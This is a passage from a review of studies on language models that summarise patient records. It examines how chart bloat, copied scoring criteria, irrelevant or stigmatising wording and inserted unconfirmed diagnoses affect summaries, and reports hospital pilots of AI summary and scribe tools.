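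Two further studies use the same kind of patients but don't vary the amount of information. According to *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026), a newer system diagnosed 95.8% of appendicitis cases correctly but only 70% to 73% of cases of the other three diseases, so the task is still hard enough to show any effect of dilution. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) rebuilt the full-information test with a new method of extracting facts from the discharge summaries, and every model's accuracy stayed the same or improved. Some of a model's apparent weakness may therefore depend on how its input was assembled.

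Dilution would probably appear in a summary as omissions, the most common errors in several of the studies of notes and discharge summaries. But those studies didn't add results to a chart and check which facts disappeared from the summary. A researcher could add 20, 100 or 500 routine results to Mr Reed's chart and count how often the summaries included the troponin tests with each number.

### Scoring criteria that become symptoms

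The prompt can cause false findings. Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, tested 11 open-weight models on interviews with 373 people, most of whom specialists had judged to be at high risk of psychosis. Interviewers ask about 15 kinds of symptom, such as suspiciousness or hearing voices, and rate each for severity and frequency from 0 to 6. The researchers divided transcripts of the first 30 minutes of each interview into 4,691 sections by symptom.

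The prompt for each section defined the symptom and what different scores meant. It told the model to rely only on explicit evidence in the transcript, then return the two scores and a three-to-five-sentence summary justifying them. The models ran at temperature zero.

Two experts checked 10% of the summaries by the best model, Llama-3.3-70B, and judged that 93.3% fully represented the transcript. But 2.7% (about 13 of some 470) contained a confabulation that affected the score. These confabulations were generally claims that a symptom was distressing or disrupted the person's daily life, which the scoring guidance mentioned but the person had not reported.

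An invented example shows how this might happen. A student says that about once a month he hears his name called when nobody is there. The guidance in the prompt says that a high score means the experience "causes distress or interferes with daily life". Because the guidance and the transcript form a single input, the guidance makes the words "distress" and "daily life" more probable in the summary. The summary then reads, "He hears his name called about once a month, which he finds distressing", although the student never mentioned distress.

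The answer format may have made this worse. In Zhu and colleagues' example, the scores come before the summary. Once the model has written a high score, it has to justify that score, and the guidance contains a ready-made description of a patient who would receive it. Asking for the evidence before the scores might help, but the researchers didn't test this.

They also didn't run the same transcripts without the guidance, so the evidence that the criteria caused these errors is the similarity in wording. Distress is common in psychiatric notes, so a model might have added it anyway. An experimenter could replace "distress" in the guidance with "loss of sleep". If the summaries then reported lost sleep that nobody had mentioned, the guidance would clearly be the source.

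In a side experiment, the researchers sometimes added relevant example cases from a clinical manual to the prompt, hoping to improve the scoring. The scoring did not improve, and in some cases the models attributed the example patient's symptoms to the person being interviewed. Examples can improve a summary, as they did for Golchini's group, but they also create a risk that the model will copy facts from them.

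At a rate of 2.7% per summary, a complete interview with 15 summaries would have a 34% chance of containing at least one error if errors were independent, and a somewhat lower chance if they cluster. The experts counted only confabulations that affected a score, so the summaries may have contained others.

Llama-3.3-70B correctly identified 93% of the assessments that met the criteria for high risk, but only 58% of those that didn't. In just over half of the 15 cases where its scores differed most from the interviewers', the experts found that it had treated an ordinary experience as a symptom, such as mistrust after being bullied. Copied criteria were therefore not the main reason for its worst scores. A reader can question these misjudgements by checking what the person said in the transcript, but someone who reads only the summary has no reason to doubt a statement that the person was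 distressed.

The same problem could affect any prompt that describes what to look for. A request to summarise Mrs Lane's chart "with attention to signs of heart failure, such as breathlessness when lying flat" includes a symptom she may never have mentioned, which the model could copy into the summary. Requiring a quotation from the chart for each sign would at least make such copying easier to detect.

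### Tone, spacing and gender

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, changed details of patients' messages that shouldn't affect the advice. They used 61 synthetic cancer cases with patients' questions and 147 health questions from Reddit, excluding conditions that affect only one sex. They made nine changes to each message, such as swapping the patient's gender or inserting extra spaces. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered each version three times at a temperature of 0.7.

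A smaller Llama model then read the answers and recorded whether they told the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician or have something further, such as a test. Because answers vary between runs, the researchers subtracted the change they saw when they asked the original question again. The table shows the remaining change in advice to manage at home, averaged over the four models. The last column covers patients whom a model told to manage at home because of the altered message, although clinicians had recommended more care.

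| Change to the message | Advice changed (percentage points) | Care wrongly reduced (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Advice about seeing a clinician changed less, by an average of 2.8 points. Overall accuracy on these messages didn't change, so improvements elsewhere must have roughly offset the added errors in one direction. Women tended to fare worse than men. After the researchers inserted extra spaces, for example, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients.

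The results for spaces and capitals are the most convincing, because those changes have no medical meaning. The results for tone are less clear, because a patient who describes a symptom more dramatically may be indicating how severe it is. A Llama model rewrote the messages in colourful language, which also made them 10% to 15% longer. Gender can also be medically relevant. One of the Reddit questions is about preventing strokes in a woman with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and a widely used risk score for that condition has traditionally counted female sex as a risk factor.

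The researchers also tested diagnosis on 1,333 exam-style and skin disease cases, leaving out the changes of tone. In one version, the model summarised its conversation with a simulated patient and then diagnosed the patient from that summary. The alterations cut accuracy by an average of 7.2 points, compared with 7.6 when the model used the conversation. Summarising didn't seem to remove the effect, but the researchers scored only the diagnosis, so the summary might have been faithful and the later reasoning at fault.

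The size of these losses is also a little suspicious. The average loss was always between 5.2 and 9.1 points, even though swapping gender, adding spaces and using capitals are very different changes. Another difference between the original and altered runs might explain part of the losses.

### Distracting sentences

An irrelevant sentence can point towards a particular wrong answer, unlike spaces and capitals, which carry no meaning. In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) added one such sentence to each question in a set modelled on the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o wrote each sentence using a medical term from a randomly chosen wrong answer. Some used the term in a joke or figure of speech, while others applied it to a bystander, such as a relative or a pet.

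In one question, a man smells of alcohol and has slurred speech. The added sentence is about his aunt's friend, who carries candy because of low blood sugar. GPT-4o answered that the man had low blood sugar and cited the candy as support.

The average loss of accuracy depended on the type of model:

| Type of model | Joke or figure of speech | Bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 3.8 points | 3.7 points |
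| General open-source | 10.9 points | 10.6 points |
| Open-source with medical training | 10.0 points | 9.0 points |

For individual models, the loss ranged from 1.3 to 17.9 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, two reasoning models from early 2025, were among the least affected. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference. Adding relevant passages from a standard medical textbook could also lower scores, with effects ranging from a loss of 10.3 points to a gain of 1.9.

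Exam questions may exaggerate the problem. They rarely include idle remarks, so a test-taker could reasonably treat an odd sentence as a clue. GPT-4o called one joke about "single-stranded DNA" a hint. The researchers didn't test doctors on the altered questions. Consultation transcripts contain a lot of small talk, which a model might more easily recognise as irrelevant. Summarising also doesn't involve a list of answer options, so a remark can't match a wrong one.

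In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) made the distracting sentences more effective and then examined how they worked. A language model wrote eight candidates for each wrong answer, and the researchers kept the one that most strongly pulled a reference model away from the right answer. Nine open-weight models lost 19 to 32 points. In one example, a remark that the patient's aunt has a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers led Llama-3.1-8B to answer "teardrop cells". The model wrote in its reasoning that the parrot was a red herring but still used it as a clue.

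The researchers then blocked the models' attention to the added sentence by giving all its tokens a weight of zero. Average accuracy for four of the models rose from 40.8% to 64.4%, close to their accuracy on the original questions. When the added sentence hinted at the correct answer instead, accuracy was 78.5%, and blocking the sentence reduced it to 65.0%. This is good evidence that the models treated the added sentence as information about the patient, because a sentence that only drew attention away from the useful facts wouldn't have raised accuracy when it hinted at the correct answer.

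Blocking is harder when nobody has marked the irrelevant sentence. Hong and colleagues' method finds the sentence with the most influence on the answer, then blocks it if it fits poorly with the rest of the case. This recovered 16.7 to 22.8 points on the altered questions but lost about two points on the originals. In a summary, the method could also block an important fact that has little to do with the rest of the case, such as Mrs Lane's penicillin rash.

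### Loaded wording in newer models

Wording still affects how models from 2025 and 2026 respond, even when the medical facts stay the same. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, invented cases of sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. The cases had neutral and stigmatising versions with identical vital signs and test results. For example, a patient who had "10/10 pain" in the neutral version was "insisting" on it in the stigmatising one.

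A single stigmatising sentence shifted the models towards less intensive treatment, and the effect grew as the researchers added more. Language that expressed doubt about symptoms had the largest effect. The answers were multiple choice, and the scoring gave full marks to the most comprehensive option, which isn't always the best care. The shift is therefore stronger evidence that wording influenced the decisions than that patients would have been harmed.

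One part of the experiment resembles summarisation. For each disease, the researchers had the most affected model rewrite the case in neutral language, keeping all the clinical facts, and then choose a treatment from its own version. This helped less than giving the model more room to reason about the original case. The researchers scored the treatment choices, not the rewritten cases, so it isn't clear how many loaded phrases remained. If a summary keeps the word "insists", the next doctor will read the same doubt about the patient without the full note to judge it by.

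## AI-written notes and unconfirmed diagnoses placed in the chart

Once a doctor signs a summary, it joins the chart and becomes part of the source for the next one. As hospitals use language models more, the models will increasingly read text written by other models. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested whether AI-written notes make the next summary worse simply by accumulating, and whether an unconfirmed diagnosis that a model adds to one note reappears in the next summary. Most of the evidence on how extra information affects models comes from diagnosis and exam questions, but this study had them write a hospital course.

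Charts were repetitive long before language models. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on how common *note bloat*, the build-up of redundant text in a patient's record, is. In nearly three million outpatient notes, the median length rose by 60% between 2009 and 2018. In 23,630 hospital progress notes, their writers had typed only 18% of the text, copied 46% and taken the other 36% from templates.

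It isn't clear that AI scribes make this worse. The review *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* cites notes that grew by 30 to 50 words, or by 542 characters in some cases. But in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, notes written with a scribe were about 690 characters shorter.

### Four kinds of inserted text

Liu's group used 300 MIMIC-III admissions for circulatory, respiratory or infectious illnesses. Seven open-weight models, most of them from 2026, wrote the hospital course from the notes written before discharge. The researchers call these models readers, and they tested Gemma-4-26B-A4B most thoroughly. Another reader, Qwen3.8-27B, also wrote the AI notes.

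The researchers inserted one of four kinds of text into each chart:

- AI summaries of the patient's notes up to that point;
- problem lists, assessments and plans copied from the patient's earlier notes;
- random snippets copied from the earlier notes;
- boilerplate, such as standard safety wording, with no facts about the patient.

The researchers put all four kinds of text in the same places and made the other three as long as the AI summaries. If a reader did worse with AI summaries than with snippets, the length or position of the added text could not be the reason.

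The *dose*, $d$, is the share of the final chart that the inserted text makes up. For an original chart of $W$ words, the researchers had to add

$$\frac{dW}{1-d}$$

words. A 10,000-word chart gains about 3,333 words at a dose of 0.25, because 3,333 is a quarter of 13,333. At 0.5 the chart doubles. The researchers aimed for notes of about 200 words, so those two doses correspond to roughly 17 and 50 extra notes. (Some charts had too few gaps between notes and received fewer, longer insertions.) Fifty would be a lot for one hospital stay, so the lower doses are probably more realistic.

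Each AI summary drew only on the original notes, so errors couldn't build up from one inserted summary to the next, as they might in a real chart.

### What the AI summaries changed

Copied text and boilerplate made little difference, even when they doubled the chart. AI summaries lowered the quality scores, and the effect generally grew with the dose. The table shows how the main reader's hospital courses differed when the chart contained AI summaries instead of copied problem lists:

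| Measure | Dose 0.10 | Dose 0.25 | Dose 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (points out of 100) | −0.35 | −0.66 | −0.93 |
| Number of claims | +2.0 | +4.1 | +5.4 |
| Claims that the doctor's version supports (percentage points) | −1.2 | −3.7 | −3.5 |
| Claims that the doctor's version contradicts (percentage points) | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| Accuracy as rated by a judge model (1 to 5) | +0.11 | −0.11 | −0.37 |

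The loss of accuracy at a dose of 0.5 was slightly larger against copied snippets, at 0.47 points. There was no loss at a dose of 0.10.

Liu's group call the effect modest, at about half the run-to-run variation of a single summary. A doctor who compared one summary from a bloated chart with one from the original couldn't tell whether bloat or chance had caused the difference. The effect shows up only as an average over many patients. But it was consistent. At a dose of 0.25, ROUGE-L fell for all seven readers, by 0.66 to 1.13 points. It also fell when a different model, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, wrote the AI notes. Qwen was affected about as much by its own notes as the main reader was.

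It is less certain whether the summaries themselves got worse, because all these scores compare them with the doctor's hospital course, not with the chart, and doctors leave most of the chart out. In *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), a model compared 2.9 million sentences from hospital notes with the doctors' hospital courses and labelled only 5.9% as directly included and 63.5% as unrelated. In the MIMIC-III study by Dua and colleagues, just over half of the chart-supported facts in Llama-3.3-70B's discharge summaries were missing from the doctors' versions.

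Extra true facts could account for the whole fall in supported claims. Suppose a hospital course makes 40 claims and the doctor's version supports 16 of them, or 40%. If the model adds four true claims that the doctor left out, the share falls to 16/44, or 36.4%. This drop of 3.6 points is very close to the 3.7 in the table, without any new mistakes by the model.

The accuracy ratings are harder to dismiss, because the judge was told not to penalise details missing from the doctor's version unless they contradicted it or were clearly implausible. But the scale depends on the number of errors, so longer summaries would tend to score lower even at the same error rate. One clear error earns a 3 and several earn a 1. If 5% of claims are wrong, a summary with 40 claims contains two errors on average and one with 46 contains 2.3. The extra errors would still be a problem for the next doctor. The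 judge was also a language model (Qwen again), and the study's clinician reviewed only the summaries from the other experiment, on unconfirmed diagnoses.

### Wording or content

AI summaries differ from copied notes in both wording and facts. To separate the two effects, the researchers had Qwen reword each copied problem list while keeping every finding and its stated certainty. If AI wording had caused the lower scores, the reworded lists should have lowered them too.

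At the three doses, the rewritten lists changed ROUGE-L by −0.07, −0.07 and 0.00 points compared with the copied lists. The AI summaries still scored 0.28, 0.59 and 0.92 points below the rewritten lists. This rules out AI wording as the main cause and leaves the content of the summaries, as Liu's group conclude.

No doctor wrote summaries for the experiment, so the control doesn't show that AI content is worse than human content. A doctor's handover note covering the same facts might have had the same effect.

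The prompt for the AI notes may also explain why the summaries grew longer. Its instructions were to list the active problems first, then supporting findings, trends and results, and to favour more detail over repetition. If a minor potassium result appears in ten such notes, the next model may include it in the hospital course as if it were important. Shorter AI notes that listed only the active problems might do less damage, but the researchers didn't try them.

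### How models use a long chart

The boilerplate result suggests that length alone does little harm, at least in charts whose original versions had no more than about 32,000 tokens. But *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that longer inputs lowered performance on four tasks even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information and the researchers had removed every distraction.

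The best recent clinical evidence comes from *ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions about decisions in 976 real pregnancies. The models received either only the relevant evidence or the patient's full history before the decision, which averaged 30,800 tokens. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the main reader model in the bloat experiment, answered 78.2% correctly from the evidence alone and 60.7% from the full history. The strongest model, Gemini-3-Flash, fell from 79.1% to 68.7%.

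Those conditions differ in more than length. Someone who gives a model the right evidence has already selected it, which is much of the work of writing a summary. Accuracy also fell as the histories got longer, but longer histories usually come from later in pregnancy, when the questions may be harder.

Models seem to perform better when the answer is a fact they can look up. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B answered 96.6% of questions correctly for the shortest quarter of records and 92.6% for the longest, although none of these records exceeded 27,000 tokens. With the pregnancy records, Gemma scored 65.0% on questions that needed one piece of evidence and 53.0% on those that required combining evidence from different dates.

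Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *LEAPS*, found a similar divide outside medicine. With inputs of 512,000 tokens, leading models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were close to perfect at finding a stated fact. But when they were asked to track balls under cups through a long series of swaps, and told not to use code, they often did no better than a simple guessing strategy. Working out a patient's current dose after six changes is a similar problem, though usually a much shorter one. A model might find all six doses in the chart and still report the wrong one as current.

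The position of a fact may matter too, but the evidence from patient records is weak. Basu (2026), in *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning*, tested old models, including GPT-4 and Vicuna, for the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models miss facts near the centre of a long input. Average accuracy was only slightly lower when the answer lay in the middle of the record (43.2%) than when it lay elsewhere (45.2%). When the records were divided into ten bands, accuracy ranged from 37.6% to 59.5%, but the best and worst of ten bands would differ somewhat by chance alone, and the worst band was 70% to 80% of the way through the record rather than in the middle.

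### Removing redundant text

If a chart is too long or repetitive, a hospital can shorten it before a model reads it. Cahoon and colleagues built a program called TRACE to do this. Epic, a widely used record system, logs which templates and earlier notes went into each new note, but not which passages came from them. TRACE searches the note for stretches of at least 50 characters that match those sources. It deletes the template text and keeps only the first instance of anything copied.

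A second step, which works without the log, classifies a sentence or paragraph as a template if the same text appears in more than five patients' charts, and as a copy if it appears more than once in the same chart.

TRACE removed 47.3% of the text in the charts of 1,000 randomly chosen patients, mostly from Stanford, but only 12% in MIMIC-III, which has no log. Two physicians examined samples of the flagged text and judged that the author had typed between 0.3% and 6.6% of it, depending on the physician and the step.

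The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract facts from the original and shortened charts of liver transplant and obstetric patients. Shortening the charts hardly changed its average score, which rose by 0.004 for the transplant patients and fell by 0.009 for the obstetric patients on a scale from 0 to 1. Predictions of outcomes such as readmission were also about as good with the shortened charts. The researchers projected that a large hospital making one request per patient visit would save $1 million to $13.6 million over three years, depending on the model.

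Cahoon's group didn't test summaries, and TRACE may not undo the damage in the bloat experiment because it mainly removes templates and exact copies, which did little harm there. It would leave in place most of an AI summary that restates old facts in new words. TRACE also keeps only the first instance of copied text, which could remove evidence that information is still current. If a doctor copies "amlodipine 5 mg" forward every day, the last copy shows that the patient is still taking it, but TRACE would delete that copy.

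### An unconfirmed diagnosis in one note

The other experiment by Liu's group concerned *diagnostic overcall*, in which a record includes an unsupported possible diagnosis that a clinician would have left out. In their example, a doctor mentions a cancer's return only because the patient keeps asking about it, and writes that it is unlikely. A model might treat this note as a sign that the doctors are seriously considering a recurrence.

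The researchers made two versions of each chart that differed only in the overcall. Qwen first made the control version by rephrasing one passage from a doctor's or nurse's note without changing its meaning. It then made the other version by adding a diagnosis to the rephrased passage as an open possibility. In Mr Reed's chart, the control might read "cough and breathlessness improving on antibiotics", and the other version might add that a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) "cannot be excluded". Since Qwen had rewritten the passage in both versions, AI wording couldn't explain a difference between the resulting summaries.

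None of the added diagnoses appeared in the patient's billing codes, and a text search did not find them in the notes. "Related" diagnoses were at least twice as common in patients with the same main illness as in patients generally, and "unrelated" ones were less than half as common.

The propagation rate over $n$ pairs of charts is

$$\pi=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}m(x_i^{+})\,\bigl[1-m(x_i)\bigr],$$

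where $x_i$ is the control chart and $x_i^{+}$ the one with the overcall. The value of $m$ is 1 if the summary of that chart mentions the diagnosis as possible or confirmed, and 0 if it doesn't. A pair therefore counts only if the embolism appears in the summary of the altered chart and not in the summary of the control. If both summaries mention it, the model would probably have raised it anyway, so the pair counts as zero.

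The main reader carried forward 24.6% of the related diagnoses and 16.1% of the unrelated ones, a gap that could be due to chance. Rates for the six readers in this experiment varied widely:

| Reader | Related diagnoses carried forward | Unrelated diagnoses carried forward | Rated accuracy on the original charts (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 31.2% | 23.9% | 2.72 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B (main) | 24.6% | 16.1% | 2.66 |
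| Gemma-4-12B | 10.2% | 6.0% | 2.35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9.7% | 7.3% | 2.28 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 6.2% | 6.5% | 2.48 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 5.8% | 2.5% | 1.92 |

The two most accurate readers carried forward the most overcalls, and the least accurate carried forward the fewest. This makes sense, because repeating "possible pulmonary embolism" from the chart isn't a confabulation. The readers were told to keep every hedge as the notes stated it, and no more than 0.6% of the summaries presented the diagnosis as confirmed.

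A better model may therefore not solve the problem, and a model that dropped every tentative diagnosis would also drop the ones that doctors had good reason to write down. It would be useful to know how often the doctors' own tentative findings reached the summaries, and researchers could measure this with the same charts, since each had at least three hedged findings. If, for example, the main reader kept 60% of those findings and 25% of the overcalls, it would be distinguishing between the two to some extent.

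The amount of text about the diagnosis in a note may also matter. When Nemotron wrote the overcalls, the main reader carried forward only 10.2% of the related ones and 8.3% of the unrelated ones. Nemotron typically added five or six words, while Qwen added 16. Among insertions of 7 to 12 words, the two models' overcalls were carried forward at nearly the same rate, about 14%.

None of this showed up in the standard scores, which were ROUGE-L, BERTScore and three ratings by the judge model. Only 2 of 70 comparisons between summaries of altered and control charts showed a clear difference, fewer than the three or four expected by chance. A hospital that monitored its summaries with these scores would get no warning, because one extra phrase barely changes a score for the whole text.

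### The clinician's check

To test the model that detected the overcalls, a clinician co-author reviewed 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which came from the altered chart. The clinician and the model agreed on 22 pairs. The model found all ten cases of propagation that the clinician identified and reported two more.

The clinician was less convinced that the insertions were all overcalls. Only 14 of the 24 were possibilities that the record didn't support. Most of the other 10 were reasonable for the patient, so the propagation rates include some diagnoses that a doctor might have wanted mentioned.

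Seven of the 14 genuine overcalls reached the summary. We can't use this to estimate how often genuine overcalls spread, because the researchers chose pairs so that the model had found propagation in half of them. The clinician thought that five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or change the patient's care. This is the study's most worrying result, but it rests on one person's judgement of seven cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the proportion is 29% to 96%.

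The insertions were also somewhat artificial, because about 95% used the exact title of a billing code, and doctors rarely write that way. A phrase like "unspecified septicemia" might influence a model more than the "?sepsis" a doctor would type, or it might have less influence because it looks out of place. The charts predate language models, and the researchers ran only open-weight models on their own machines. The leading commercial models might behave differently, though the pattern among the six models that read the charts gives no reason to expect them to carry forward fewer overcalls.

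Some evidence suggests that AI scribes in clinical use put wrong diagnoses into draft notes. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analyses doctors' comments on tools they were using, and some doctors reported that the scribe had invented conditions the patient didn't have. Comments like these can't show how often this happens, or how many of the errors remain in the chart after the doctor's review.

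The experiment also covered only one round of summarising, while a real chart may go through many. If each summary of a chart independently had a 24.6% chance of repeating an overcall, at least one of five summaries would contain it 76% of the time. If instead some overcalls always spread and the rest never did, the figure would stay at 24.6%. The true figure is probably between the two. However, both calculations assume the chart stays the same between summaries. If Mr Reed's doctor signs a summary that mentions a possible embolism, it will appear in two places in the chart given to the next model, and the second mention will look like another clinician's opinion.

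## Summaries in hospital and clinic use

A doctor who corrects a draft summary before signing it can keep its mistakes out of the chart, and so out of later summaries. Hospitals and software companies rely heavily on this review. The studies comparing models with physicians provide little evidence of how well it works, because their reviewers were looking for errors, while a doctor on a ward is mainly trying to discharge a patient safely.

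### Draft summaries on a hospital ward

For ten weeks in 2025, the 11 doctors on a Stanford-run ward at Sequoia Hospital in California received a morning email with a draft hospital course for each patient. They could use the draft, edit it or ignore it. *JAMA Network Open* published the results in May 2026, and Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) adds details about individual cases.

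The tool, MedAgentBrief, ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026), the model first writes a draft from the admission note and the last daily note. It then works through the remaining notes in date order, adding important information and tagging each new statement with the note it came from. A final step checks the draft for unsupported claims.

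The researchers had tested this method on 30 past patients. For each patient, doctors chose three essential facts from the original discharge summary. According to a panel of ten language models, GPT-4o's summaries included 48% of these facts with a single prompt and 65% with the step-by-step method. Some of the missing facts may not have been in the notes. Across all the models and methods, the rate of contradictions ranged from 10% to 25%. One summary described a patient as having started the blood thinner apixaban, when doctors had switched them to it from another drug.

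In the ward pilot, doctors used text from the drafts in 219 of 384 final summaries, or 57%. They also gave detailed feedback on 100 drafts, judging each as it stood before any editing:

| Doctors' feedback | Drafts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| At least one omission | 25 |
| At least one inaccuracy | 20 |
| At least one hallucination | 2 |
| No potential for harm | 88 |
| Potential for mild harm | 11 |
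| Likely to cause moderate harm | 1 |
| Likely to cause severe harm | 0 |

The doctors thought harm was unlikely in nine of the 11 mild cases. (Stanford's article gives 21 mild cases, but that would make 110 ratings for 100 drafts.)

In the moderate case, the draft said a patient had changed from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It didn't mention that the patient had finished a nine-day course of treatment, or that the oral antibiotics were a preventive measure for an unrelated condition. The next doctor might have thought the infection still needed treating. Yet independent reviewers decided this draft posed no risk, so even the study's most serious rating varied with the reviewer.

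epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) gives three reasons for many of the omissions. Some events happened after the model had written the overnight draft, some laboratory and pathology results weren't in the notes, and the model left out some details because it didn't recognise their importance. A better model would probably help only with the last of these. The others depend on when the tool runs and what it can read.

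Average burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a 0-to-4 scale, below the usual cutoff of 1.33 for clinically significant burnout. The P value was .03, but only ten doctors completed both surveys and there was no comparison group. A quieter ward or enthusiasm for a new tool might also have lowered the scores. A separate measure of mental workload didn't change significantly.

The doctors believed they were saving more than ten minutes per summary. In the record system's logs, five of the seven doctors with earlier data saved at most 2.9 minutes, and the other two became slower. Stanford's researchers suggest that revising a draft feels like less effort than writing one. The logs measured time spent in the discharge summary, so they may have missed time saved on reading the chart. The study can't show whether the work felt easier because the doctors typed less or because they checked less,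 which would be useful to know for safety.

Stanford kept using MedAgentBrief for six months after the pilot, then switched it off in April 2026 because the supplier of its record system was about to introduce a similar tool. The pilot's safety results don't automatically apply to the replacement.

### What voluntary feedback leaves out

The Stanford doctors chose which drafts to comment on. They gave feedback on 88 of the 219 drafts they had used (40%), but on 12 of the 165 they hadn't (7%). Some of the unused drafts may have been good, but the doctors probably didn't use others because they were poor.

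This could distort the results. Suppose, for example, that 10% of the used drafts and 30% of the unused ones had some potential for harm. The feedback would then contain about 12 such drafts in 100, as it did in the pilot, but the true rate across all 384 discharges would be nearly 19%.

Doctors can also report only the errors they notice. If a doctor overlooks an invented test result, they rate the draft as harmless. The ratings describe unedited drafts, so they don't show how many errors remained in the summaries that doctors signed. Even if doctors reported every error, finding no severe cases among 100 drafts would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, or about 11 in 384 discharges.

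The form of the feedback matters too. In Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten doctors at the University of California, San Diego, tried out a chart summariser built into Epic's record system. They used recent patients' records, but in a test environment before the tool went into use. The company that supplied it required a simple rating for each of 208 summaries, and the doctors marked 133 as positive and 75 as negative. They also wrote comments on 147 of them, which two reviewers sorted by type:

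| Type of comment | Times mentioned |
|---|---|
| Accurate or relevant | 71 |
| Missing information | 46 |
| Technical limits, such as how much text the tool could read | 27 |
| Suggestions about format | 23 |
| Confusing information | 20 |
| Irrelevant information | 17 |
| Too long, slow or repetitive | 11 |
| Hallucination or other error | 5 |
| Possible bias | 1 |

Some positively rated summaries also drew criticism in the comments, so a hospital that collected only the ratings would have missed those problems. The comments are incomplete too, because nobody explained the ratings of the other 61 summaries, and a doctor who hadn't read the whole chart could easily overlook an omission. The figure of 46 is therefore best read as a minimum.

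The tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and could handle only 8,192 tokens, including its own output. For one patient, that was enough for just two notes. Current models can read far more, so complaints about this limit should mostly disappear. More capacity wouldn't necessarily fix other problems, though. One summary left out a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant even though the tool had read the note that mentioned it, and a summary for a colonoscopy listed bunions and chickenpox. Emergency and primary care doctors had to use the same standard prompt, which may explain some of the poor choices about what to include.

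One error concerned aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. According to the doctor's comment, the summary had "moderate" where the cardiology note had "severe", which could delay treatment. The paper's discussion seems to describe the opposite substitution, which could lead to unnecessary treatment.

The comment about bias concerned a summary that omitted premenstrual dysphoric disorder, although the patient's medication for it had changed. The doctor wondered whether the model tended to disregard women's symptoms. To find out, someone would have to compare how often the tool leaves out similarly important conditions in men and women, since one omission isn't enough to tell.

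### Correcting nearly every note

Clinicians in a Dutch study of an ambient scribe said they reviewed and adjusted nearly every summary. Van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient scribe in general practice*, observed 12 GPs and trainee GPs in 264 consultations before they started using the scribe and 271 afterwards. The scribe cut the time spent on notes, including corrections, by about 43 seconds per consultation, but consultations didn't become clearly shorter.

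The GPs reported that the summaries left out risk factors and other essential information. Almost all of them had to type in their physical examination findings themselves, because they hadn't described them aloud in enough detail. Summaries tended to be worse for follow-up visits, phone calls, and conversations in which patients switched languages.

Even after these corrections, the final notes contained 20% fewer examination findings and measurements, such as pulse or temperature, than the notes the GPs had written without the scribe. The treatment plan section had 57% more words but only 18% more relevant facts.

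van Linschoten's group suspect that GPs put less effort into the examination section because the scribe had already written the rest. They conclude that manual adjustment is not necessarily an adequate safeguard. An edit shows that the doctor changed something, but it doesn't show that they found everything that needed changing. However, the single researcher who counted the facts knew which notes came from the scribe, and nobody checked the notes against the transcripts. Some of the missing findings may reflect examinations that the GPs didn't do.

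The scribe also affected how some GPs worked. One said that summarising was part of their clinical reasoning and that they might lose that part by delegating it. Another became less inclined to chat with patients, because small talk made the summaries less accurate.

Doctors may like a scribe even if it often makes errors. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, an August 2025 survey of UK GPs, 32% of the 141 who used a scribe said errors occurred often or always, and 14% reported errors with significant to critical implications. Yet 55% rated the scribe's documentation as better than their standard notes.

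### Errors that doctors caught and errors that reached the record

Ravi Parikh, an oncologist at Emory University in Atlanta, found a repeated mistake within a week of testing a tool that summarised his patients' histories. MDedge's *AI in Medicine* reports that when a man with prostate cancer had a slightly raised prostate-specific antigen result, the model recorded it as disease progression. Such small rises are normal variation in the test. Parikh reviews all his notes after a visit, so he caught the mistake before it reached the chart.

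As a specialist, he knew how much the test normally varies, and because the model repeated the same mistake, he could learn to look for it. A GP who read "disease progression" in an oncology summary would have less reason to question it and might tell the patient that his cancer was getting worse.

*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy London man in his mid-20s who was invited to an eye screening for people with diabetes, although he had never had diabetes. The next day, during a routine blood test, a nurse questioned the diagnosis, and they looked through his records together.

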